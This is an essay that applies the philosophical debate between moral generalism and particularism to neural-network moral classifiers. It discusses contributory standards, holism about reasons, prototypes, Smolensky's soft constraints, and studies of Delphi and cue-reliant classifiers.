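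Jackson, Pettit and Smith need something between this and a slogan like "killing is wrong". According to Cullity and Holton, they defend finite principles that connect descriptive conditions with verdicts, and are willing to accept that a reason in one case may not be a reason in another. But finiteness is a weak requirement, since a list of billions of weights is finite. Guarini's requirement is stronger. He calls a claim or a list of conditions surveyable if a person can use it as a premise in practical reasoning, and he reserves the word "standard" for what is surveyable. A true description too long to use could be called a "principle" by stipulation, but it couldn't guide anyone.

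Generalists argue that a principle can explain people's judgments even if they never reason from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can explain why someone argues well by crediting them with a grasp of the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", without supposing that they ever use the rule as a premise. Likewise, a pattern too complex to survey could explain the verdicts of a network, which doesn't reason from premises. But a researcher who can't state the pattern will struggle to check whether the network has learned it, or to distinguish it from a long list of remembered cases.

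A pattern can consist of several parts instead of one long rule. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that anyone who reliably judges new cases must rely on a finite number of features that can serve as reasons, and a finite number of conditions that affect those features in regular ways. Critics reply that this overestimates moral skill, which may be wide-ranging and still fail in entirely new circumstances. But the proposal divides the pattern into parts that one could look for separately, and Guarini's contributory standards do the same in more detail.

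### Strong and weak contributory standards

On the strong conception, a contributory standard fixes both the direction in which a feature counts and how much it counts. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a case has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The total is then

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where each $w_i$ is the same in every case, and the action is permissible if $S$ is above zero. If killing has a weight of −5 and defending one's own life has a weight of +6, killing in self-defence comes to +1.

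A network with one input for each feature and no hidden units computes its output from a weighted sum with fixed weights, so each feature must add the same amount to the sum in every case where it is present. Hidden units remove this restriction by allowing the effect of one feature to depend on which others are present.

Guarini prefers the weak conception, which fixes only the direction. If contributions still add up, one can write it as

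$$S(c) = \sum_i d_i\, m_i(c)\, x_i,$$

where $d_i$ is always +1 or always −1, and $m_i(c)$, which is never negative, depends on the rest of the case $c$. The addition is a simplification. Väyrynen warns that moral considerations may not combine by simple adding, and a weak standard doesn't require them to.

Several kinds of condition can change $m_i(c)$, including amplifiers, which increase it, and attenuators, which reduce it. Many people think that killing is worse if the killer planned it, although planning may not be wrong in itself. The same fact can be an amplifier in one case and an attenuator in another. Guarini contrasts bank robbers who plan how to kill the tellers with a country that defends itself against invasion and plans how to kill enemy soldiers within the laws of war. In the second case, planning may make the killing less bad because it helps keep the killing under control.

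Enablers and disablers determine whether a feature counts at all. Breaking a promise normally counts against an action, but perhaps not if circumstances made the promise impossible to keep. Being able to keep the promise is then an enabler, though it isn't itself a reason to keep it.

Guarini allows the list of amplifiers and attenuators to be any length, because a weak standard doesn't specify how much a consideration counts for or against an action. But the list of enablers and disablers must be surveyable. Otherwise, we could say only that killing sometimes counts against an action and sometimes doesn't, which no particularist would dispute.

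It is unclear whether such lists ever end. Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism, imagines a generalist repairing the claim that promises always give reasons by adding conditions. The promise must not be to do something immoral, nor must anyone have extracted it by duress, and there is no obvious place to stop. He also argues that a promise combined with all its conditions would no longer be a reason. It would only guarantee that it contains a reason, and he doesn't see why a reason should need that guarantee. That seems right about the person who keeps the promise, but someone trying to predict a network's next verdict needs the guarantee, or at least most of it.

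Guarini also argues for constant directions by applying the pattern argument to individual features. Suppose a learner has met one case with features A and B and another with features B, C and D, and must now judge a case with A and D. If the roles of A and D in the earlier cases carried no information about their roles elsewhere, the learner could not use those cases to judge the new one. It would have to store a separate verdict for every combination of features. To use the old cases, it must carry over some tendency of A and some tendency of D. This is a good argument against the idea that features have no direction at all outside a given case, but a tendency that usually holds would be enough for learning. The stronger claim that the tendency always holds, subject to a short list of disablers, needs separate support, and Dancy himself accepts that reasons can have default directions.

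### Testing a feature in isolation

Applying any of this requires a way to tell whether a feature counts for or against an action. The traditional method is to imagine that the feature is the only relevant one and ask what the verdict would be. If killing were the only thing that mattered about an action, the action would be wrong, so killing counts against an action.

In his encyclopedia entry, Dancy argues that this test doesn't make sense. Any feature would trivially settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. Imagining the feature entirely alone, without even irrelevant features, is incoherent, since no action could be kind and have no other properties. Some features may also give reasons only when another feature does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other, Dancy holds that one prisoner has reasons only if the other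 does. He compares the test to judging a footballer's contribution to today's win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

Enablers make the problem worse. They are relevant, so the test removes them along with everything else. One would then have to say how breaking a promise counts without considering whether anyone could have kept it.

Guarini accepts the objection and changes the test. The new test removes only the other contributing features, rather than everything else that is relevant, and leaves the enablers and disablers in place. To test killing, one removes lying, promise-breaking and so on, but keeps whatever determines whether killing counts. The football comparison then loses some of its force, because the pitch, the ball and the rules all stay.

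The change requires that no feature be both a contributor and an enabler, since otherwise one could not remove the other contributors and keep the enablers. A feature that counts for or against actions therefore may not also switch another such feature on or off, though it may still amplify or attenuate one. For example, defending one's life can count in favour of an action and also make the killing count less heavily against it, as long as the killing still counts somewhat.

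Guarini defends this view of killing with a story about a cave. A large man is stuck in the only exit, and everyone inside will die unless they kill him. In a second version they can get out by wounding him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort to move. Killing the man seems morally more similar to wounding him than to asking him to move. This is easy to explain if killing and wounding both count against an action, even when saving the others outweighs them. If saving the others cancelled the moral objection to killing, nothing would count against killing the man, and it should resemble asking him to move.

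Other examples fit the restriction less well. Väyrynen mentions the view that pleasure often makes an action better but contributes nothing when a sadist enjoys a victim's pain. The victim's pain surely counts against the action. If it also stops the pleasure from counting, then it is both a contributor and a disabler, which Guarini's test rules out. A defender could answer that the pain only attenuates the pleasure's contribution, so the pleasure still counts very slightly in the action's favour. Many people would find that hard to believe, and a tiny contribution would be very hard to distinguish from none in a network.

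Networks do make one part of the test easier. A researcher can't produce an action that is only a killing, but can describe a killing to a network without including the motive or consequence, as Guarini did with his own network. However, if the network was trained on complete cases, its response to a partial description may not carry over to them.

### Moral grammar

The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail similarly argues that people have a moral grammar, a body of principles that they apply without being able to state them, much as speakers apply the rules of their language. The idea comes from John Rawls's 1971 comparison of moral theory to Noam Chomsky's linguistics.

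Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, divides Mikhail's case into two arguments. The first is that people can judge a potentially unlimited number and variety of new actions after limited experience, and that unstated principles best explain this ability. This is close to the pattern argument, but it is about what is in people's heads, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith were concerned with what right actions share. The second is that children acquire a moral sense so quickly and easily that part of it must be innate. This argument depends on the first, because asking how children acquire a moral grammar assumes that there is one.

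Mikhail also proposes that the grammar uses one set of rules to convert what a person sees or hears into a structured description of acts and omissions, then applies moral rules to that description to produce a verdict. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, defends this approach and tests the candidate principle that a person ought to do something only if they can. He reports experiments in which ordinary people's judgments followed the principle, contrary to earlier findings. In Guarini's terms, this principle is an enabler, the same one that stops an impossible promise from counting.

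Martin objects that people's judgments show patterns which Mikhail's rules don't account for. Men and women judge some cases differently, and people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Martin concludes that either Mikhail has the wrong rules or moral judgment doesn't work like a grammar. The first option is compatible with implicit principles, because "helping a relative counts in favour" is also a contributory standard. The objection is stronger against the claim that everyone is born with the same rules, but the case that moral classifiers learn implicit principles doesn't depend on that claim. If a small network trained only on verdicts ends up with a contributory standard, such standards can arise without an innate moral grammar.

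### What the view predicts

If a network has learned a weak contributory standard against killing, adding a killing to a case should move its output towards "impermissible" whatever the rest of the case contains. To test this, a researcher can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the agent kills someone or allows them to die, and vary the motive and consequence from pair to pair. This measures the effect of killing only relative to allowing someone to die, which may itself count against an action. Since other features may outweigh the killing, the researcher has to look at the output before rounding it to 1 or −1.

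Suppose killing lowers the output from −0.5 to −0.9 when the motive is money, and from 0.8 to 0.6 when it is self-defence. The second action is still permissible, but both outputs have fallen, as a weak standard requires. The strong conception also requires the fall to be the same size in both pairs, measured on the total input to the output unit, because the final function compresses differences near 1 and −1. If the output rose in a third pair, either the standard would be false of that network or the pair would contain a disabler. The researcher needs to list the disablers beforehand, because adding a new one after each failure could reconcile any standard with any result.

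## The case that learned verdicts rest on similarity without principles

Particularists doubt that anyone could write such a list of disablers in advance. They think a feature need not always count the same way morally, and that a good judge doesn't need it to. Dancy supports this view with one claim about how reasons work and another about what learning requires.

### Holism about reasons

Holism about reasons is the claim that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Dancy gives two examples in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the red look is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no longer any reason, even an outweighed one, to believe it is red.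 Similarly, an action's illegality is often a reason not to do it, but if the law wrongly interferes in private matters, the illegality may be a reason to do it, as a protest.

The claim goes further than earlier doubts about moral rules. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that no rule determines what to do overall, but that certain considerations, such as having made a promise, always count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some particularists now also reject the idea that certain considerations always count.

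The drug example isn't about morality, and the law example doesn't have to be. Dancy argues that moral reasons probably behave like other reasons, because nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, and it would be odd for a group with no clear boundary to have its own logic. That presumption is fair, but it allows for exceptions, possibly including killing.

Generalists can reply that only derived reasons vary in whether they count for or against an action. Dancy's example is his son Hugh, who is expecting him in London. Hugh's expectation gives Dancy a reason to go if Dancy promised to, and otherwise perhaps none. On this view, the promise is the underlying reason, and it always counts. Illegality could also be a derived reason, if it matters only because of things like harm or unfairness. Dancy responds with counterexamples to the supposedly constant reasons. Wiping a torturer's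 brow is considerate, but that hardly counts in favour of doing it. A generalist can then say that considerateness was never a basic reason either, so examples alone may not settle the dispute.

Past cases can still guide judgment if holism is true. According to Dancy, experienced judges know a range of ways in which a feature can matter, much as speakers know a range of uses of "and". The word joins two people in "John and Mary" but marks a continuing increase in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and speakers understand both without relying on a core meaning. Someone who has seen cruelty matter in one case can suspect that it matters in the next and check, but they can't infer that it must.

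### Dancy's appeal to networks

In his early work, Dancy said little about how anyone acquires this ability. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* (2016), the philosopher Nate Jackson complains that Dancy called the ability "contentless" and credited it to a successful moral education without explaining how such an education works.

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy responded to critics who held that people learn moral concepts from instances, and that the instances must resemble one another in ways only a generalist can accept. He argued that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, and used neural networks to show why.

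Tuck's doctoral thesis, *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement* (2025), quotes Dancy's argument at length. Dancy distinguishes a network's response to a particular case from its lasting competence, which lies in its connections. How those connections represent a concept such as generosity depends on the network's training, and the acts it learns to recognise as generous need not share a common pattern. Dancy concludes that a network could learn to classify actions as wrong even if they had few features in common, and even if the same property counted in favour of one action and against another. It could also make an informed guess from an incomplete description.

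Dancy extrapolated from how networks had performed on other tasks, and Tuck objects that he simply assumed moral information would be no different. The later success of moral classifiers largely answers that objection. But a network trained without moral rules may still have learned some. Guarini's 2010 paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, used networks trained on moral cases to question whether such networks support Dancy at all.

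A tiny network shows that Dancy was right that fixed weights don't force a feature to have a fixed direction. In a version of the drug example where everything is either red or blue, one input is 1 if the object looks red and 0 if it looks blue. The other is 1 if the observer has taken the drug. Hidden unit $h_1$ is 1 if at least one input is 1, and $h_2$ is 1 only if both are. The output is $h_1 - h_2$, where 1 means "red" and 0 means "blue".

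| Object looks | Drug taken | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | no | 0 | 0 | 0 (blue) |
| red | no | 1 | 0 | 1 (red) |
| blue | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 (red) |
| red | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 (blue) |

A red look raises the network's output without the drug and lowers it with the drug, as holism describes. Yet one short rule describes everything the network does: trust the look unless you have taken the drug, in which case reverse it. Holism about a feature is compatible with a simple rule for when the feature's effect reverses, so Dancy needs more than holism to show that a network has no principles.

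The philosopher Paul Churchland reached a similar view of moral knowledge from how the brain works. In *Rules*, he compares moral knowledge to the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master, and argues that no living creature could search through a vast number of rules and apply the relevant ones in time to act. He suggests that the knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between brain cells, which experience adjusts and which all work at once. The argument about speed is a good objection to rules that someone has to look up, but it is weaker against implicit principles, because a standard built into the connections would work just as fast without being looked up.

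### Shapelessness and prototypes

Dancy's claim that wrong actions may have few features in common is close to the idea that the moral is descriptively shapeless. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, rightness is shapeless if the complete non-moral descriptions of all possible right actions have nothing in common.

According to the pattern argument, nobody could learn to use "right" if right actions followed no pattern. Dancy answers with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people learn many concepts from typical examples, or prototypes. Typical birds fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks have no feathers. People still call them birds because they have enough of the typical properties. In the same way, an action might count as right because it has enough of the properties typical of right actions, even if no property belongs to all of them.

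The reply works against the demand for a common feature, but in its simplest form it undermines holism. Suppose a network stores one typical right action, with features $r_i$, and one typical wrong action, with features $q_i$, and gives each new case the verdict of the nearer one. If it measures nearness by ordinary straight-line distance, the case $x$ is nearer to the right action whenever

$$2\sum_i (r_i - q_i)\,x_i + \text{constant} > 0.$$

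Each feature now has a weight, $r_i - q_i$, that is fixed across cases. This is a strong contributory standard. Having feathers always counts towards being a bird, even for an animal that isn't one.

For a feature to favour different verdicts in different contexts, the network needs several prototypes for each verdict. It might store a justified protest as one kind of right action and an ordinary theft as one kind of wrong action, so that illegality brings a case closer to the protest in some contexts and to the theft in others. The more prototypes a network needs, the less its verdicts follow a common pattern. At the extreme, it stores every training case separately and judges a new case by its neighbours, which is about as close to similarity without principles as a classifier can get.

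### Three strengths of holism

Dancy distinguishes an extreme version of holism, in which features are reasons only in context, from a moderate version, in which a feature can have a default direction that the context may reverse or cancel. Guarini splits the extreme version in two and calls the stronger one ultra holism.

For an ultra holist, killing someone to escape a burden that others have imposed counts for or against an action only as an indivisible whole, so neither the killing nor the escape contributes anything on its own. Guarini argues that this leaves no way for some cases to be more alike than others, since likeness depends on the parts that cases share. All cases would be equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. A new case would be no nearer to one verdict than to the other, so the learner could only memorise.

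In Guarini's version of extreme holism, the killing and the escape contribute separately, perhaps in opposite directions, but neither has any tendency outside the case in which it occurs. Cases can still be more or less alike. By Guarini's argument, however, a learner that carries tendencies over to new cases is treating features as having default directions, which is moderate holism, and a learner that doesn't has no basis for judging those cases.

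The argument is convincing against ultra holism but less so against extreme holism, because a learner can compare descriptions without deciding whether any feature counts for or against a verdict. Guarini's learner, from the earlier example, has judged a case with features A and B and another with B, C and D, and is now given one with A and D. The new case differs from the first in two features (B and D) and from the second in three (A, B and C), so the learner copies the verdict on the first case without working out which way A counts.

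Guarini could answer that sharing A pulls the new case towards the first verdict, which is a kind of tendency. But A would pull the other way where the nearby cases with A have the opposite verdict. A better objection is that counting differences gives shoelace colour as much importance as killing. To judge well, the learner must find out from old cases which differences matter, but it could learn how much a feature matters without learning which verdict it favours. That would fit Dancy's remark that a judge learns from experience what to look out for.

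### Default reasons and the cave

Dancy himself came to accept default reasons. Tuck reports that in 2004 Dancy defined a default reason as a consideration that gives a reason unless something prevents it. It arrives "switched on", but the context may switch it off. Dancy also offered a way to recognise one, which Guarini calls the explanation test. A default reason needs explaining only when it fails to count in its usual way, whereas other features need explaining when they do count. For example, we don't ask why a violent attack was wrong, but we would ask how shoelace colour could decide a moral question.

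Guarini tests this on the case of a man stuck in the mouth of a cave, whom the people inside must kill, gravely wound or merely ask to move. Many readers think killing him is permissible, and some of them also think that, because it saves so many lives, the fact that it is a killing no longer counts against it at all. Guarini thinks it still counts, but colleagues press him to explain why, and he has to answer that the killing is much closer to the wounding than to the polite request. Killing is therefore a default reason that counts here in its usual way and still needs explaining, which the test rules out.

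A particularist can fairly reply with a distinction that Dancy draws in an interview Tuck quotes, between what makes an action wrong and what gives someone reason to believe it is wrong. Guarini's colleagues wanted a reason to believe that killing still counts, and may not have needed an explanation of why it does. This reply protects the definition of a default reason, but it leaves the test of little use to anyone who doesn't already know which features count in a given case.

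The test is even harder to apply to a network, since nothing inside a network marks which of its responses call for an explanation. A researcher could instead define a feature's default direction as the one it has most often. Tuck objects to this idea in ethics, drawing on Väyrynen's thought experiment about a world where people normally extract promises by manipulation. Promises there would usually give no reason to keep them, so a default based on frequency depends on what the world happens to be like. In a network, it would depend on the training set. If most promises in the training cases were coerced, promise-breaking might end up with no default at all, or the opposite one.

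Even a very reliable default isn't a standard in Guarini's sense, because a standard needs a surveyable list of the conditions under which it does and doesn't apply. If killing nearly always lowered a network's output but nobody could list the exceptions, the network would have something like a default reason against killing without having a standard. Particularists can therefore accept strong regularities in a network, as long as the exceptions can't be listed.

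### Local structure

Tuck thinks particularists should give up default reasons as well, since these guarantee nothing about morality as a whole. In his view nobody can know morality's overall shape, because that would require surveying every situation people could ever face, including those that depend on things not yet invented, as nuclear weapons once were. Ross listed seven basic duties, but a case that fitted none of them would have forced him to add an eighth. Tuck argues that not knowing the overall shape doesn't matter, because people only ever decide about the situation they are in. They need to know its local shape, meaning which reasons are present and how they compare in weight.

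A network has local structure that a researcher can measure by taking one case, changing its features one at a time, and recording how the output changes. The results describe the network near that case and may be quite different elsewhere. Generalists also expect networks to have local structure, so finding it supports neither side. The dispute depends on whether the results agree across cases. If killing lowers the output near every case, the results together amount to a contributory standard, even if the network only ever handles one case at a time.

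Tuck's reason for giving up on the overall shape also doesn't apply to every network. A small classifier with a few dozen possible phrases accepts a limited number of cases, so a researcher can run them all. A language model accepts any text, so it is more like human judgment in this respect.

Tuck also denies that learning from cases fully explains moral judgment. It doesn't explain how anyone judged the first cases, or how people handle a situation unlike any they have met. For a network, the labels solve the first problem by supplying those initial judgments, but the second remains. A network will return a verdict on a case far from everything in its training set, but the nearest training cases give little reason to trust that verdict.

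### Whether a fixed network could satisfy a particularist

Once training stops, a network's weights are fixed, and its formula determines a verdict for every possible input. Sukristiono (2025) notes in *Debunking Moral Generalism* that when the philosopher John McDowell discussed whether morality can be codified, he had in mind exhaustive principles from which one could deduce what to do. A fixed network's formula is exhaustive in this way. If having such a formula were enough to refute particularism, no fixed network could be a particularist judge.

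But probably no person could be a particularist either. If human judgment depends on the physical state of the brain, then a complete description of that state would also determine a verdict on each case. Particularism would then be false for reasons unrelated to morality. Its defenders have a stronger position if they deny only that judgment depends on principles a person could state and use. A fixed network can be particularist in that sense.

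Generalists might also find a constant core beneath Dancy's changing reasons in the output weights of a fixed network. In the output formula $y = g(\sum_j v_j h_j)$, each weight $v_j$ is the same in every case, so as long as $g$ is an increasing function, each hidden unit always pushes the output in the same direction. This is true even of the drug network, where $h_1$ always pushes towards "red" and $h_2$ towards "blue", even though the look of the object does not always push the same way. But every network of this design has such a core, including one trained on random labels, so the core amounts to a moral standard only if the hidden units respond to something that people could recognise as a moral consideration.

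Guarini describes a possible result that would partly support both generalism and particularism. Mathematical analysis might show that certain features tend strongly to count one way and that no network could master the cases without these tendencies. That would favour generalism, but particularists would also have support if the exceptions were too numerous to list in ordinary language. He adds that nothing suggests his own simple network is like this.

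### What the view predicts

If a network judges by similarity without principles, the same feature should push its output towards "impermissible" in some contexts and "permissible" in others. The drug network shows that such reversals aren't enough to rule out principles, because one condition may account for all of them. Particularists predict that no short list of conditions will account for when the reversals happen.

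Paired cases, such as those that differ only in whether the agent breaks a promise, can also test this. The researcher uses half of the pairs to draw up a list of conditions and the other half to check it. Suppose that breaking the promise raises the output in 100 of 1,000 fresh pairs, and that the list has two conditions: someone extracted the promise by threats, or the promise was to do something immoral. If 95 of the 100 pairs and few other pairs meet at least one condition, the network has something very close to a standard with two exceptions. If every new batch of pairs calls for new conditions, the particularist description fits better.

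Poor training could also make a network change direction unpredictably. These changes are better evidence for particularism if they recur in networks trained from different starting weights and if people who judge the same cases agree with the verdicts.

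## The case that networks learn neither principles nor moral similarity

A network's verdicts on new cases can match people's even if it has learned nothing about morality. It may have learned which words go with disapproval, or its verdicts may depend on influences too fine-grained for any moral rule to describe exactly. It may also have learned a general distinction between good and bad that covers bad manners and risky shortcuts as well as theft.

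### Verdicts from cues

People rarely describe wrongdoing in neutral words. A story about a cruel act is likely to contain words like "sneered" or "helpless", and a story about a kind act is likely to have a warmer tone. Training strengthens whatever predicts the labels, whether it is a moral reason or a word that tends to appear alongside it.

High accuracy on new cases doesn't rule this out. Developers usually test a classifier on cases they set aside from the same collection, so a cue that goes with a verdict in the training cases goes with it in the test cases too. Suppose one classifier has learned a moral standard, another has learned only cue words, and the two disagree on a share $\delta$ of the test cases. Their accuracies, $A_1$ and $A_2$, can differ only because of those cases, so

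$$|A_1 - A_2| \le \delta.$$

If the cues suggest the wrong verdict in 10 of 1,000 test cases, the cue classifier can score 99% while the other classifier scores 100%. A larger test set from the same source would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't widen it.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticise the project of learning ethics from labelled text, with Delphi as their main example. They argue that even a model with low error on held-out cases can at best reproduce the verdicts its labellers would have given if polled when they supplied the labels. In an earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), they add that there is no reason to expect such a model to have a sense of ethics that generalises. They argue that it is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a sample of situations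 represents all those that call for moral judgment. If they are right, there is no obvious test set that would show whether a model's ethics generalise.

They also point out that the model receives only a text description of a situation. Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". The first phrase could describe a harmless attack with a cheeseburger or the stabbing of a person who is holding one. The rating makes sense on the first reading but is puzzling on the second, and we can't tell from the rating alone which reading, if either, produced it.

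One way to look for cues is to make small edits that reverse the correct verdict but leave most of the wording alone. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, did this with Moral Stories, a collection of short texts about people who act well or badly. In one edit, the cigarettes that a child gives her classmates became candy cigarettes. The classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, got 99.55% of the original test cases right but only 51.58% of 188 edited stories. It had almost certainly judged the unedited versions of those stories correctly, so to get this near-chance score it must have changed its verdict in about half of them and kept the old one in the rest. When the edit changed only the object involved, as with the cigarettes, the classifier got 6 of 23 right.

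Fitzgerald also inserted false verdicts into the text, for example by writing that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space. Accuracy on 227 such stories was 77.09%.

These results show that the classifier relied on cues, but they do not rule out that it also used other information. It did change half of its verdicts after very small edits, and it resisted most of the false statements. It also made no errors on 324 stories in which Fitzgerald swapped the characters' genders or names. The study is small, its author wrote and labelled the edits, and RoBERTa is much weaker than current language models. The study is good evidence that a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while relying heavily on cues, but weak evidence about how much current models rely on them.

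One reply to the point about polling is that, to predict how a group of people will judge new cases, a network has to find what their verdicts depend on. If they judge partly by contributory standards, a good imitation may have to contain those standards. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi's answers to morality questionnaires, despite some inconsistencies, tend to mirror the principles of the groups that labelled its data. So a network could both imitate a population and have implicit principles, but it could not show that the principles are right. Talat and colleagues contrast ethics with guessing the weight of an ox, where the average guess can come close to a fact that anyone can check. A majority verdict on a moral question has no such fact to check it against, and the majority may be prejudiced.

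### Rules as approximate summaries

Even a network that ignored cues might not follow any moral rule exactly. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) distinguishes the conscious rule-following that beginners rely on from the intuition that he thinks produces nearly all skilled performance. He proposes that intuition works like a network in which each concept people use to describe the task is a pattern across many units, rather than a single unit, and that this pattern varies with context.

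His example is coffee. One could look for its pattern by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder would include features such as brown liquid touching porcelain, which would be missing if one had started with a can of coffee. The network therefore has a family of overlapping patterns for coffee rather than a single pattern that is the same in every context. The same could be true of killing. Subtracting the pattern for "Jill threatens Jack for money" from the pattern for "Jill kills Jack for money" might leave a different remainder from the same subtraction in a case of self-defence. A standard about killing would then refer to something with only a rough counterpart in the network.

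Smolensky treats each connection as a soft constraint: in effect, if one unit is active, another should be active too, or should not be. Unlike a hard rule, a soft constraint has no consequences by itself, because others can override it, and only the whole set determines the output. He therefore thinks any account in terms of killing, promises and harm will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compares such an account to classical mechanics, and one in terms of units and connections to quantum mechanics. The classical laws describe large objects well, but they are approximations.

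On Smolensky's view, it may be a mistake to ask which rule a network follows. Suppose "killing is wrong except in self-defence" matches 97% of a network's verdicts on killings, and "killing is wrong except to prevent a greater harm" also matches 97%, although the two rules disagree about some cases. Someone who thinks the network contains a rule will want to know which one. Smolensky can answer that both rules only summarize the same weights.

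Smolensky says he is formulating this position, not arguing for its scientific merit, so it needs evidence from actual networks. It also allows for exceptions, such as the small network that judges colours under the influence of a drug, which has a short and exact description in ordinary concepts. An approximation can still be informative, and Smolensky thinks theorists should work out where the rule-based description holds and explain why.

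Generalists have a more direct answer, because a contributory standard, which other considerations can outweigh, already resembles a soft constraint. Suppose that no unit in a network responds only to killing, and that adding a killing lowers the network's output by 0.4 in one case, 0.2 in another and 0.03 in a third. There may be no short formula for these amounts, but if the output falls in every case, the network has a weak contributory standard against killing. Smolensky's view allows this, because he denies that a description in ordinary concepts can be complete, formal and precise all at once, and "adding a killing always lowers the output" is precise but far from complete.

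This answer doesn't imply that every network is generalist. Smolensky's constraints connect units to each other, and connecting killing to a verdict takes a very large number of them. A researcher has to test whether their combined effect on the verdict has a constant direction.

Language models are harder to assess because they can also follow rules stated in words. Smolensky foresaw this, arguing that a network that could process language could store a rule as a sentence and apply it step by step, until practice had adjusted the weights enough to do the task without it. When a language model writes "killing is wrong" and reasons from that sentence, it is using a stated principle, but the verdicts it gives without written reasoning may depend on something else.

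### Regularities without practical wisdom

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that regularities of any kind fall short of good particular judgment. If they are right, a network with only rough regularities doesn't support particularism, even though particularists never expected exact principles. They start from Aristotle's distinction between good habits and practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a network trained on many praiseworthy decisions could match the morality of a "nice teenager", who means well and usually acts well. Such a network would have learned which response is probably right in each kind of situation. A wise person also knows when to depart from the usual response and what to do instead. Groff and Symons think no rule, however long, covers this except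 the unhelpful one of doing what a wise person would do.

Groff and Symons give examples in which different kinds of value compete. Gauguin left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti, and some people excuse him because of the paintings, though they would not excuse a bad painter. Someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums gets the chance to see a favourite band but would have to stay away overnight. Hospitals sometimes must choose between respect for an individual patient and fairness to everyone who needs treatment. Groff and Symons ask how a network trained on examples of respect and examples of fairness could determine which should prevail. A further training set might enable it to choose, but they suspect that this new ability would itself need to be ranked against others.

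That regress is less of a threat to moral classifiers than it looks, because they are trained on the single task of matching verdicts on whole cases, not on separate tasks for respect and fairness. Whoever labeled a case has already weighed the two. If the labels come from wise people, the network can learn from how they resolved such conflicts, though it may do badly on conflicts unlike any in its training set.

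The rest of the argument depends largely on how Groff and Symons define practical wisdom. They hold that it is by definition a power that can't be described in terms of regular sequences, so no amount of success would show that a network had it. Dancy is more favorable to networks, but if Groff and Symons are right, even a network that judged purely by similarity would lack what a good particularist judge has. Groff and Symons acknowledge that little of this will persuade Kantians or utilitarians, who see no need for the distinction between the nice teenager and the wise adult.

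### A general sense of good and bad

Gauguin's choice was between his art and his family, and in the geraniums example a promise conflicts with the promiser's own enjoyment. A network could handle such conflicts by placing everything on one scale from bad to good, but that scale would not be specifically moral.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment. Elliot Turiel argued in 1983 that people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention by how serious they are, how widely the rules against them apply, and whether an authority could permit them. Jonathan Haidt in 2001, and Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich in 2007, treated moral judgment as part of a broader capacity to evaluate conduct. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examines whether language models have a separate capacity for moral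 judgment.

The training data give some reason to expect networks to learn a general capacity for evaluation rather than a specifically moral one. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi's examples mix several kinds of judgment. Delphi answers "It's bad" both to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and to killing a bear to please your child. It answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee while pregnant, a matter of health, and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, a matter of religion. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021) describes Delphi's training set as a moral textbook for machines, but it also includes judgments that aren't moral. Training that gives an unhealthy drink and a cruel act the same label does little to make a network distinguish them. Ordinary English also uses "good", "bad" and "should" for both moral and non-moral judgments, so pretraining may have a similar effect.

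The similarity that such a network learned would not be moral similarity, because nearness in its similarity space would reflect how bad things are rather than what makes them bad. A minor theft might lie closer to a rude remark than to a major theft.

There is direct evidence that 14 language models use some of the same components for moral and other norms, although they also represent which kind of norm is at stake and make slight use of that information. A network with shared components could still have learned implicit principles. To follow the standard "killing counts against an action", it has to pick out killings and consistently count them against the action, whether or not the same components also respond to bad manners. But the hypothesis casts doubt on the idea that the network treats moral wrongs as a separate category.

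Turiel's criteria suggest a way to test whether a network has a category for moral wrongs. A researcher could take cases of talking in class and cases of hitting a classmate, and add to each that the teacher allows it. If the network treats hitting as a moral wrong in Turiel's sense, permission should do much more to excuse the talking. If permission excuses both to the same extent, the network may treat them as bad acts that differ only in severity.

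### Varying words, content and type of norm

Researchers can't tell the three accounts apart by testing ordinary cases, but the accounts make different predictions when researchers vary the wording, the action or the type of norm one at a time.

| What changes | If the network uses cues | If rules are only approximate | If it has a general sense of good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, with the same action | The verdict follows the wording | Wording may have some effect, mostly in close cases | The verdict stays the same |
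| The action, with nearly the same wording | The verdict stays the same | The verdict usually changes as a rule predicts, with scattered exceptions | The verdict changes if the new action is better or worse |
| Type of norm, with similar wording | The type makes no difference | No definite prediction | The same components do the same share of the work |

To test whether a network has components specialized for moral judgment, a researcher might compare how it processes a moral violation (mocking a crying child), a breach of manners (interrupting a speaker) and an imprudent act (skipping a safety check). If it has such components, it should rely on them much more for the first than for the other two. If that difference appears only when the prompt contains the word "morally", the components are responding to the word.

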